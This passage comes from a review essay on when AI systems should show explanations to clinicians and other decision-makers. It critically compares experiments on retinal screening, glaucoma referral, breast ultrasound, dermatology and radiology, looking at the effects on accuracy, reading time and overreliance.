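Here *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next state, α controls the size of the update and γ sets the weight of future rewards. When optimizing for accuracy, the researchers set γ to 0, so the policy gives whichever help led to the most correct answers in that state.

Two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, tested the policies. In both, people made significantly more accurate decisions with the accuracy policy than when they always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition were right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people alone. In the second, people with a low need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI.

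These gains depend on information that no real system has. As a stand-in for the AI's uncertainty, the state recorded whether the AI was right, and the accuracy policy mostly showed recommendations when it was right and withheld them when it was wrong. With only two options, a system that knew this could have given the correct answer every time, so beating the AI alone is less impressive than it sounds. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that the simplification is unrealistic, but Harvard's engineering school describes the system as accounting for the model's confidence. With a real confidence score, the policy would also withhold some correct advice and show some confident errors, and the gains would be smaller.

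Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy, but no more than when they always received recommendations with explanations. In the second experiment, learning did not differ significantly between the policies. People with a low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations, but they also overrelied more on the AI, possibly because they thought about the explanation and found it convincing.

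The records also show how often people asked for help, which the 2021 meal experiment did not report. When help was available on request, people with a high need for cognition opened it 52% of the time. Those with a low need for cognition opened it only 21% of the time, so they often went without help.

### Treating aliens under time pressure

The value of help also depends on how much time it takes. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using a simulated medical task in which online participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of if-then rules linking symptoms to medicines, so participants needed no medical knowledge. The best medicine earned one point, a correct but less effective one earned half a point, and a wrong one earned nothing. The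 AI recommended these 60%, 20% and 20% of the time, respectively, for an average score of 0.70.

Some participants saw a recommendation and explanation before answering. Others answered first and could then revise. A mixed group got one of these two kinds of help or none, chosen at random for each alien. In a first experiment, 159 people alternated between shifts with and without timers, but once they had worked under a timer, they stayed fast without one. The researchers therefore assigned another 316 people to work with or without a timer for a whole 20-minute shift. The recommended limit with a timer was 60 seconds per alien.

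| Help | Score, no timer | Seconds per alien | Overreliance | Score, timer | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice before answering | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Advice after answering | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
| Mixed | 0.73 | 76 | 50% | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

Without a timer, the three kinds of help did not differ significantly. With a timer, seeing the advice first saved 14 seconds per alien compared with answering first. But people who saw the advice first followed it in 59% of the cases where it was wrong or not the best, compared with 44% when they answered first. Average scores were still similar because seeing the advice first also led people to follow it more often when it was correct.

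Without a timer, people in the mixed group relied more on advice shown before they answered than people who saw such advice every time, including when it was wrong. Earlier research had found the same pattern and called it a scarcity effect. People seem to have trusted rarer help more, which counts against the hope that showing explanations less often will make people read them more carefully. The effect did not appear under time pressure. It may also be different when the recommendation is always visible, because here recommendations and explanations were shown together.

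Swaroop and colleagues also split participants into two halves by how much they overrelied on the AI. Under time pressure, the half that overrelied more scored 55% on hard questions when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. The other half were fast and accurate when they saw the advice first. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that only people who overrely more should have to answer first.

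*Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with the same alien task. Participants first answered probe questions in which the AI's recommendation was deliberately wrong. Two well-chosen probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether a person would be in the half who overrelied more on later questions. The system then chose the type of help based on this classification, the difficulty of the question and the AI's uncertainty. For example, it did not show an uncertain recommendation to someone who tended to overrely.

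Personalised help made these people, who would otherwise have made the most mistakes, more accurate than the other policies did. The other half performed about equally well with every policy. On average, people answered at least as quickly with personalised help as with the other policies.

A hospital could not use such probes on real patients, because that would mean deliberately giving their doctors wrong advice. It could instead use old scans with known diagnoses in a training session. But doctors may behave differently in training, and a tendency that is stable for 20 minutes may change over a year.

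### A test with doctors

No published study appears to have given clinicians treating real patients a system that learns when to explain. The closest experiment, *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), used a fixed rule to adapt explanations to doctors' trust. It recruited doctors through the online platform Prolific, with 20 in each condition. The doctors diagnosed 30 synthetic patients with help from a simulated, well-calibrated AI that was right 71% of the time. After each case, they learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

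Doctors' trust in the AI predicted how they responded to its diagnoses. When trust was high, they switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. In the rule above, low trust raises *u*₀ and high trust raises *o*₀. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore showed reasons for the AI's recommendation when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high.

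In experiments with doctors and with laypeople answering science questions, this method reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Pausing when trust was high reduced overreliance, but pauses did not help with underreliance. The results suggest that a system should choose what kind of explanation to give as well as when to give one. However, the method depends on doctors rating their trust after every case, and attempts to infer trust from people's behaviour instead were not accurate enough.

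Srinivasan and Thomason also criticise Modiste for assuming that a person will keep responding to each type of help in the same way. Each interaction can change a person's trust, so the effects a system has learned may go out of date.

### What would change in a hospital

A learning system in a hospital would need a lot of data. Suppose an explanation reduces the chance that a radiologist follows wrong advice from 50% to 40%. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting this effect requires about 385 wrong recommendations with the explanation and 385 without it. If 6% of recommendations are wrong, the radiologist would have to read nearly 13,000 scans with known diagnoses. At 60 scans a day, this would take more than 200 working days and would measure only the average effect of one type of explanation.

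The exercise study had 3,408 recorded decisions for 256 combinations of state and help, or about 13 per combination. That was enough partly because the state revealed when the AI was wrong. Pooling data from many clinicians makes the policy easier to learn but less personal.

Learning also requires experiments. A system like the one in the quiz has to try displays that may be worse, which in medicine could mean withholding an explanation that would have prevented a missed cancer. Offline learning avoids experiments during later use, but someone must first collect records of clinicians working with different displays. A hospital that has always shown explanations has no records of what its clinicians do without them. It could collect some safely by having clinicians read old scans without explanations. With real patients, it could vary the display only where nobody has good reason to think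 one version is better.

The choice of reward matters just as much. In the alien task with a timer, people who saw the advice first earned about 65 points per hour, and those who answered first earned about 50. A system that maximised points per hour would show the advice first, even though this increased overreliance. A hospital that often doesn't know the correct diagnosis might reward something easier to record, such as reading speed or agreement with the AI, but rewarding agreement would teach the system to produce overreliance.

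A reward for quick, accurate decisions also does not account for whether clinicians keep the skills they need when the AI is wrong. In the exercise study, the weight λ makes this trade-off explicit, but somebody still has to set it. Buçinca and colleagues argue that users rather than managers should choose a system's goals. They also want users to control whether the system tracks traits such as their motivation to think, because employers could use such data to discriminate.

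Finally, clinicians may find a learned policy hard to predict. With a confidence threshold, they can learn that a missing explanation means the model is confident. Under the accuracy policy in the exercise study, missing help usually meant that the AI was wrong. Under other policies, it might mean that the clinician is an expert or that the available explanation tends to mislead. Swaroop and colleagues found that the help people saw early in a session affected how they used the AI later, so changing the policy could also disrupt clinicians' habits. Telling clinicians why an explanation is missing, and letting them open it anyway, would make the display less confusing but would take up some of the time saved by hiding it.

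### Personalised explanations in radiology

Savage, Sulam and colleagues, writing in the American Journal of Roentgenology in 2026, proposed using human feedback to personalise the style, complexity or timing of explanations for radiologists. They suggested two methods that developers already use to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the main model learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation trains the main model directly on the comparisons, without a second model. A radiologist might, for example, repeatedly choose between a heatmap and a short written explanation until the system learned which to show.

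Under the proposal, developers would build the feedback mechanism, vendors would organise the data and support the training, and hospitals would collect feedback and monitor the results. Personalisation would be unnecessary for simple tasks such as measuring an aneurysm, where an outline on the image may be enough. The explanations would also have to be reliable before they were personalised. Some heatmaps look much the same whether they come from a trained network or one with random settings, and personalising them would not make them informative.

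The proposed framework has not been tested, and its weak point is that the reward depends on which explanation radiologists like. In the meal experiment, people who were better at resisting wrong advice tended to like the system less. A radiologist comparing two explanations on a new scan doesn't know whether the recommendation is right, and could easily prefer the more convincing explanation of a mistake. Hospitals could reduce this problem by collecting preferences on old scans and revealing the diagnosis first. Radiologists could then choose the explanation that would have best exposed an error or supported a correct answer, although they would be judging with hindsight.

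## Eye disease and breast cancer: whether explanations cost or save time

Showing explanations selectively saves clinicians time only if explanations slow them down. Some developers have designed systems on the assumption that they do. One such system is NaIA-RD, described in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. The system circles suspicious spots only when it predicts disease, rather than when it is uncertain or a clinician asks. Its developers cite an earlier study, which concluded that heatmaps made the people grading the photographs more accurate and more confident but slower.

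The slowdown may not last. The review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes what appears to be the same study and adds that grading time rose at first but fell as the graders gained experience.

### Boxes that shortened the search

Explanations saved time in an experiment reported in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The model divides a retinal photograph into small overlapping squares, scores each one for signs of diabetic retinopathy, and averages the scores to reach its answer. To explain that answer, it draws up to 12 boxes around the highest-scoring squares. Unlike most heatmaps, the boxes therefore show what the model actually used.

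The boxes were also fairly accurate. On photographs where eye doctors had marked the signs of disease, 96% of the boxes contained at least one of these signs. The figure was 97% for moderate disease but only 78% for mild disease, which doctors find hardest to see.

Six ophthalmologists then judged whether photographs showed any retinopathy. They did this without AI, with the model's answer and confidence, and with the answer, confidence and boxes. Each task had 60 photographs, 20 each of healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease. The researchers chose them so that the model was right on 15 of every 20, an accuracy of 75%, compared with 91% on the full test set.

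| Photographs | Accuracy: no AI | AI | AI and boxes | Seconds: no AI | AI | AI and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% | 15.8 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| Mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% | 15.2 | 17.5 | 12.1 |
| Moderate disease | 78% | 82% | 81% | 13.8 | 11.7 | 10.1 |
| All | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |

(The paper doesn't give the accuracy for moderate disease, but it follows from the other figures. With boxes, for example, the doctors gave 283 right answers out of 360. Of these, 98 were for healthy eyes and 88 for mild disease, which leaves 97 out of 120 for moderate disease.)

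The AI's answer made doctors more accurate but no faster. Adding boxes cut the time per photograph by about a quarter, but the further gain in accuracy was small and not statistically significant. The gain looks larger for mild disease, from 61.7% to 73.3%, but that could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.13).

The boxes probably saved time by shortening the search. Early retinopathy may show up only as a few tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and a doctor who sees the answer "disease" without boxes has to search the whole photograph for whatever the model found. This would explain why doctors who had only the AI's answer took longest over mild disease, and why boxes saved them more than five seconds on those cases. The boxes saved less than two seconds on moderate disease, which is easier to spot. Checking the boxes saved time overall, which is a negative cost in the cost-benefit account of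 when people check explanations.

The evidence has several weaknesses. Three of the six doctors co-wrote the paper and had also marked the lesions used to test the boxes. The statistical analysis treated all answers as independent, although each doctor gave 180 of them, so the *p*-values are probably too small. One result also looks wrong. The paper reports that, when the model was right, doctors were more accurate with boxes than with the AI's answer alone (*p* < 0.0001), which is hard to reconcile with a total gain of only ten right answers in 360.

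Task order may also have affected the times. The paper numbers the tasks from 1 to 3 and doesn't mention randomising them. If everyone used the boxes last, they had already practised on 120 photographs. However, doctors were no faster in the second task than in the first, so practice seems unlikely to explain the whole saving.

### Explaining only mild disease

The results for each grade give a rough estimate of what would have happened if the system had shown boxes only for mild disease, where they seemed to help accuracy most.

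| Policy | Accuracy | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Never show boxes | 76% | 15.2 |
| Show boxes only for mild disease | 80% | 13.4 |
| Always show boxes | 79% | 11.1 |

The times are averages across the three grades and are slightly below the overall times in the paper. The estimate assumes that doctors would read a photograph without boxes as they did in the task where no photograph had boxes.

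In this experiment, the selective policy would have produced only four more right answers in 360 than always showing boxes, a difference well within what chance could produce. It would also have taken 2.2 seconds longer per photograph, or just over two minutes for a set of 60.

Doctors would probably lose more time in ordinary screening, where most eyes are healthy. In the researchers' full test set, 74% of photographs showed healthy eyes, and doctors took 5.1 seconds longer over these when they had no boxes. Hiding the boxes on healthy eyes alone would add more than six minutes per 100 photographs.

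No real system could follow this policy, because it would first have to diagnose which eyes had mild disease. Doctors would also soon learn that boxes meant disease. A real trigger would have to use the model's confidence, so it would show boxes for some healthy eyes and some with moderate disease, and would hide them when the model wrongly classified an eye with mild disease as healthy with high confidence.

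The model's confidence might also have been a poor guide to which photographs the doctors found difficult. The study included five of the model's mistakes in each grade by design, so mild disease was harder for the doctors but no harder for the model. In ordinary use, photographs that are difficult for doctors are probably more often difficult for the model too, since faint signs of disease are hard for both to detect.

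### Glaucoma referrals, where explanations took longer

Gomez, Breininger and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*, found that explanations took time. Glaucoma is an eye disease that can cause permanent vision loss, sometimes before patients notice symptoms. The researchers asked 87 optometrists to decide whether patients should see a specialist within three months, within three to twelve months, or not at present. A decision counted as correct if it matched whether and when the patient later had surgery.

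Each optometrist judged 20 patients, five with each of four displays. One display had no AI, and another gave only the AI's recommendation. A third added the three risk factors that contributed most to it, such as a thin layer of nerve fibres in the eye. The last added a scorecard, which started at 470 points and adjusted the total for each measurement. In one example, the patient scored 342, and any score below 395 meant an urgent referral.

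| Display | Median seconds per patient | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 51% | – |
| Recommendation only | 28 | 58% | 77% |
| Recommendation and risk factors | 33 | 60% | 92% |
| Recommendation and scorecard | 33 | 62% | 85% |

The recommendation alone made optometrists faster and more accurate than they were without AI. Practice may account for some of this, because everyone judged the patients without AI first. The three AI displays then appeared in random order, so the comparison between them is more reliable. Each explanation added about five seconds per patient, and neither significantly improved accuracy.

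Showing the risk factors also made optometrists significantly more likely to follow wrong advice than showing the recommendation alone. But each person saw only one wrong recommendation per display, and Gomez and colleagues urge caution about this result.

The explanations probably saved no time because the risk factors came from measurements already on the screen, so there was little to search for. After reading the risk factors, the optometrist still had to decide whether they made an urgent referral necessary, and no single measurement was enough to decide that.

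Even so, only 2.3% of the optometrists preferred the AI without explanations, while 54% preferred the scorecard.

### Breast ultrasound, where more explanation could lower accuracy

Marking a location on an image does not always help either. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians, 17 of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign tumour or malignant tumour. The clinicians judged ten images without AI and then ten with each of four AI displays, which gave more and more information:

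- **Label:** the AI's diagnosis.
- **Probabilities:** the label and the AI's probability for each of the three diagnoses.
- **Location:** the above and the suspected position of the tumour.
- **Detailed location:** the above, with areas of high and low confidence marked separately.

Clinicians were more accurate with any of these displays than without AI. With the label alone, they were right about 74% of the time, and adding probabilities made almost no difference. Accuracy was about seven percentage points lower with either location display. The simpler location display took about as long to use as the label alone, while the detailed one took roughly 55% longer.

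The drop in accuracy is only moderate evidence against explanations. All the clinicians saw the displays in the same order, so some may have been tired by the time they reached the location displays. The researchers also counted anyone who agreed with the AI as having given its diagnosis, so if the AI made more mistakes in the later sets, accuracy would have fallen even without any effect from the explanations. The paper doesn't report how often the AI was right in each set.

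Still, it makes sense that the location was less useful here than in the retinal photographs. A radiologist can often see the mass on an ultrasound image without help. The difficult part is judging whether it is malignant, which a mark around it doesn't show.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), a second paper on the same experiment, reports the effect of the AI's confidence. Clinicians took about 50% longer than with the label alone when confidence was below 90%, but their time did not change significantly when it was 90% or higher. Low confidence may therefore slow clinicians down without any further explanation, which is part of the purpose of an uncertainty-triggered explanation. But the low-confidence images were probably also harder to judge, which would have taken more time anyway.

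The paper's further conclusion that high AI confidence led to overreliance and made clinicians less accurate may rest on a misprint. According to the results table, accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with high confidence (*p* = 0.020) and by 8.7 points with low confidence (*p* = 0.675). These two *p*-values are probably swapped, because the estimates for high and low confidence have similar margins of error for every other outcome in the table. If so, clinicians were significantly less accurate only when the AI was unsure, as one would expect on harder images, and the experiment provides no evidence that high confidence misled them.

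### Explanations that clinicians can check at a glance

In the wider literature, Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. Some of the variation may come from how easily clinicians could check the explanations.

A clinician can check an explanation at a glance if it points to something visible and recognisable. But the explanation saves much time only if seeing that thing also answers most of the clinical question.

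| Explanation | Quick to check | Still to be judged |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes on a retinal photograph | Whether a box contains a sign of disease | Whether there are signs outside the boxes |
| Tumour location on an ultrasound image | Whether there is a mass | Whether the mass is malignant |
| Risk factors for glaucoma | Whether they match the patient's record | Whether they justify an urgent referral |
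| Scorecard for glaucoma | Whether the points add up | Whether the points suit this patient |

For decisions with several steps, one explanation may be quick to check and another more complete. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists who used AI to work out how far a cancer had spread. Marks on the lesions let them verify each lesion but not the reasoning that led from the lesions to the stage. The explanation they trusted most followed clinical reasoning more closely but took more mental effort. To save time, a system could show this longer reasoning only on request or when the model is uncertain, and still show the marks every time if they save time.

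A quick check can still mislead. Djoumessi and colleagues showed two clinicians 30 photographs that the model had wrongly classified as diseased with high confidence. The boxes typically contained real abnormalities, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, but too few or too mild for a diagnosis. A hurried doctor could see a real abnormality in a box and accept the wrong classification.

### When faster reading means less scrutiny

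Doctors may read faster because they find the evidence sooner or because they stop looking sooner, and the retinal experiment can't fully distinguish between the two. When the model was wrong, doctors were faster with boxes than with its answer alone (*p* = 0.003), but the researchers detected no change in accuracy. There were only 90 such answers in each task, so the experiment could easily have missed a change of ten percentage points in either direction.

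The time saved on healthy eyes is also a little worrying. The instructions to the doctors suggest that boxes appeared on healthy eyes mainly when the model had wrongly classified them as diseased. If so, most healthy eyes had few boxes or none, and doctors may have read them faster because they took the lack of boxes to mean nothing was wrong. Even a system that always offers explanations can therefore create false reassurance.

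Chest X-rays provide more direct evidence. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, gives more detail on the experiment that compared explanations of the individual case with explanations of the model in general. In the experiment, 220 physicians each read eight X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The case explanations were boxes around the areas that supported the AI's diagnosis, and the general ones were similar images from past cases. The boxes reduced the time physicians spent considering the advice and made them quicker to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Physicians usually failed to reach the right diagnosis when the advice was wrong, so a large part of this quick agreement can't have come from effective checking.

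When the advice was correct, radiologists were more accurate with boxes than with similar images only if the AI's confidence was low, while physicians from other specialties were more accurate with boxes only if it was high. Everyone in the experiment saw some kind of explanation, so it didn't test whether showing one was better than showing none at either level of confidence. The results therefore don't establish that specialists benefit from explanations when the AI is uncertain. This may be the study that Jackson and colleagues describe as finding that experts benefited from explanations of low-certainty advice. If so, the evidence for showing explanations when the AI is uncertain is weaker than their summary suggests.

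If a trial records only reading time, quick verification and careless agreement both look like success. With boxes, an ophthalmologist saves about four minutes on 60 retinal photographs. This is a benefit if the boxes direct the doctor to the signs of disease and the doctor still checks the rest of the image. But on the full test set, the model missed 29% of the eyes with retinopathy, and a doctor who looks only inside the boxes would probably miss most of those too.

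## Skin disease and radiology: written explanations tested on physicians in 2026

A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any diagnosis, including a wrong one. Reading an explanation takes longer than glancing at a box on a photograph, so a hospital would save more time by showing written explanations selectively than by showing boxes selectively. Studies published in 2026 tested written explanations on physicians, and their results seem to conflict.

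### Skin disease: the prediction alone or with reasons

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of showing an AI model's diagnosis to primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the final version of this preprint in August 2026. The 153 physicians each looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions, such as Lyme disease and eczema, and typed up to three diagnoses for each photograph. The image-recognition model was right on about 79% of them. One group saw only its prediction and confidence. Each of the other three groups also saw one type of explanation: a heatmap, similar images with the predicted diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

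The task was so hard that, without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. AI raised this by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with the written explanation, an average gain of 21.5 points. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. But Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) shows that the 8.1-point gap could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the text to 4.4 points better.

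Relying too little on the AI reduced these physicians' accuracy far more than the choice of display did. If they had always typed the AI's prediction first, they would have been right about 79% of the time instead of 33%.

The physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, and Xu and colleagues conclude that they resisted its wrong predictions. This is weak evidence, because most of the physicians' first diagnoses were already wrong, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have overrelied on the AI without becoming less accurate. A comparison with 320 medical students supports the conclusion better, because on the same task the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

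The written explanations helped physicians in one way, by bringing their confidence closer in line with their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows when a diagnosis is doubtful can refer the patient to a specialist. That match is more useful than the general rise in confidence and trust that *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports among dermatologists who saw explanations in text and marked regions.

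### When persuasion helps and when it harms

Xu and colleagues also asked 623 members of the public whether photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right on ten of them. The table shows by how many percentage points each display raised or lowered people's accuracy.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
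|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations persuaded people most, whether the AI was right or wrong. They still produced the largest average gain in accuracy, because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. With effects of that size, they would raise average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

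This is a problem for showing explanations only when the model is uncertain. If a system showed the text only for photographs on which the model was right half the time, people would do about one point worse on those photographs than with the prediction alone. This estimate assumes that the text would be as persuasive for those photographs as for others, although a low stated confidence might make people warier. It also gives a missed melanoma and a false alarm the same weight, although they are not equally bad.

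The public was also a poor judge of the written explanations. When the AI was right, people did better with written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor than with poor heatmaps or poor sets of similar images. This helped them only because the prediction happened to be right.

### Diagnosing before or after seeing the AI

Some participants gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output and could then revise it, as in one of the cognitive forcing designs. The rest saw the output from the start and reconsidered their answer after it disappeared. The two groups' final answers were about equally accurate. Among physicians, the estimated difference was two points, with a confidence interval from nine points in favor of one order to five points in favor of the other.

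The evidence that seeing the AI first raises reliance comes from a count of participants Xu and colleagues call "deferential", who were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians with written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. Each of the eight combinations of display and order had only about 19 physicians, so this is a difference of around four people. The count also includes physicians who would have got the hard cases wrong anyway. Among the public, the deferential share rose by 8.4 points on average, which was not statistically significant.

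Asking physicians to commit to a diagnosis first is a sensible precaution, but this experiment doesn't show that it makes them more accurate. It also lets the system respond when the physician and the AI disagree. Xu and colleagues suggest giving a short reason in routine cases, and fuller evidence, such as similar images or conflicting features, when the physician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. They did not test this or any other selective policy, because each participant saw the same kind of display for all 12 photographs.

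### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Written explanations did better in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, April 2026). The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI scans, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The other three each received advice from GPT-4 in a different format: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons for and against each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

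| | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| GPT-4's first diagnosis right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct.)

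Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those shown the short answer and 9.7 points more accurate than those shown the list. The short answer often included a brief explanation, although Spitzer and colleagues describe it as having none. The 7.2-point difference therefore measures the benefit of long explanations over brief ones or none.

The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes. The table supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the short answer, so the reasoning's advantage over the short answer must have come mostly from cases when GPT-4 was right.

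Part of the advantage may have come from GPT-4 giving more correct answers. Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer, and here GPT-4 got 16 of 20 cases right instead of 15. That extra correct diagnosis could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. The list included the right diagnosis in 16 cases but put it first in only 13.

Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, but it had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong. The reported percentages imply eight such cases. On these, radiologists were right 90% of the time with the short answer, 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 96% with the list. These cases were easy, with radiologists right 78% of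 the time even without AI, so there was little room for the formats to differ.

The list's poor result is also relevant to what to show when a model is unsure. Radiologists given five alternatives followed wrong first choices more than twice as often as those given other formats, although Bansal and colleagues had hoped that explaining alternatives, as in their two-sided highlights, would make people question doubtful recommendations. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from considering anything else. Their experiment didn't vary the format with GPT-4's confidence or let radiologists request an explanation, so it didn't test whether a list would work better if shown only in uncertain cases.

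### Why the two studies disagree

Written explanations were 8.1 points worse than a bare prediction for skin disease and 7.2 points better than a short answer in radiology. A true benefit of about three points would fit both studies, because the confidence interval for radiology (0.3 to 14.2 points) overlaps slightly with the one for skin disease. Several differences between the studies could still have affected the results.

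Written reasons were easier to check in the radiology task than in the skin task. One radiology case described a woman with a blind, painful eye, a mass behind it and many masses in her liver. GPT-4's explanation cited these facts to support a diagnosis of melanoma that had started in the eye and spread, and a radiologist could compare each step with the description. When an explanation says that a mole has an irregular border, the physician still has to decide how irregular a border has to be. The chance that checking reveals an error, which is part of the earlier inequality for when checking is worthwhile, was therefore probably higher in radiology.

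In the skin study, one model made the prediction and another wrote reasons for it afterwards, so the text could not alter the prediction. In the radiology study, changing the format could also change the AI's diagnosis. The skin study is therefore a better test of whether reading reasons helps, although its result is less precise.

Expertise could explain the disagreement if people need to know a field well to benefit from written reasoning. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience and were working in their own specialty, while the primary care physicians averaged six years and were diagnosing diseases that a dermatologist would often handle. In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu similarly argues that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner. But radiologists with more than 12 years in radiology had similar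 results to those with less. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an earlier experiment on chest X-rays in which annotations clearly helped physicians who were not radiologists but helped radiologists only slightly. Expertise may matter more for written arguments than for marks on an image.

The order of display is a weaker explanation. The radiologists gave only one answer per case and could read the advice first. Some of the primary care physicians had to answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis and late ones did little. In the skin study, however, both orders led to about the same final accuracy.

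The overall error rate explains even less, because the AI was right about 79% of the time in the skin study and 65% to 80% of the time in the radiology study. A more important difference is that its accuracy varied with the display format only in radiology. This variation and the ease of checking are probably the main reasons the studies disagree. If so, the radiology result supports asking a language model to reason before it answers, but it is weaker evidence that clinicians need to read the reasoning.

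### Good reasons for wrong diagnoses

A third study, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, looked more closely at what makes a wrong suggestion convincing. Taehee Lee, Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital asked ten readers to judge 100 chest-imaging cases. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, the readers first chose from several possible diagnoses without help. In a later session, they did so with suggestions and reasons from one of two language models, assigned at random.

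AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that GPT-5 was right 76% of the time and GPT-4o 27%. GPT-5 received a radiologist's written description of each image, while GPT-4o received the image itself. GPT-5's accuracy therefore depended partly on an expert having already picked out the important findings.

The researchers report their results as odds ratios. The last column translates each into what would happen to a probability that was otherwise 50%.

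| Factor | Reader's mistake | Odds ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better written reasons | Rejecting a right suggestion | 0.79 | 44% |
| Better written reasons | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 1.71 | 63% |
| Greater reader expertise | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.54 | 35% |
| Greater reader confidence | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.80 | 44% |

Better reasons reduced underreliance but increased overreliance by more. In one case, the model wrongly suggested that a mass in a woman's chest wall was synovial sarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer. Its reasons scored four out of five for quality and described the mass's location and appearance on the CT scan. Four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Checking these features would not necessarily have exposed the mistake, as with the boxes around real but minor abnormalities in the retina.

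When the model's confidence was high, the odds that a reader would handle a suggestion appropriately were 3.8 times as great, though the effect was weaker among experts. A model's confident suggestions are usually right more often, so even a reader who accepted everything would handle more of them appropriately. The result therefore doesn't show that readers resisted confident errors. It suggests that readers need more help with uncertain suggestions, but better-written reasons may be the wrong kind of help. The study provided reasons for every suggestion, so it didn't test whether readers would do better if reasons appeared only for some.

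### Marks on brain scans

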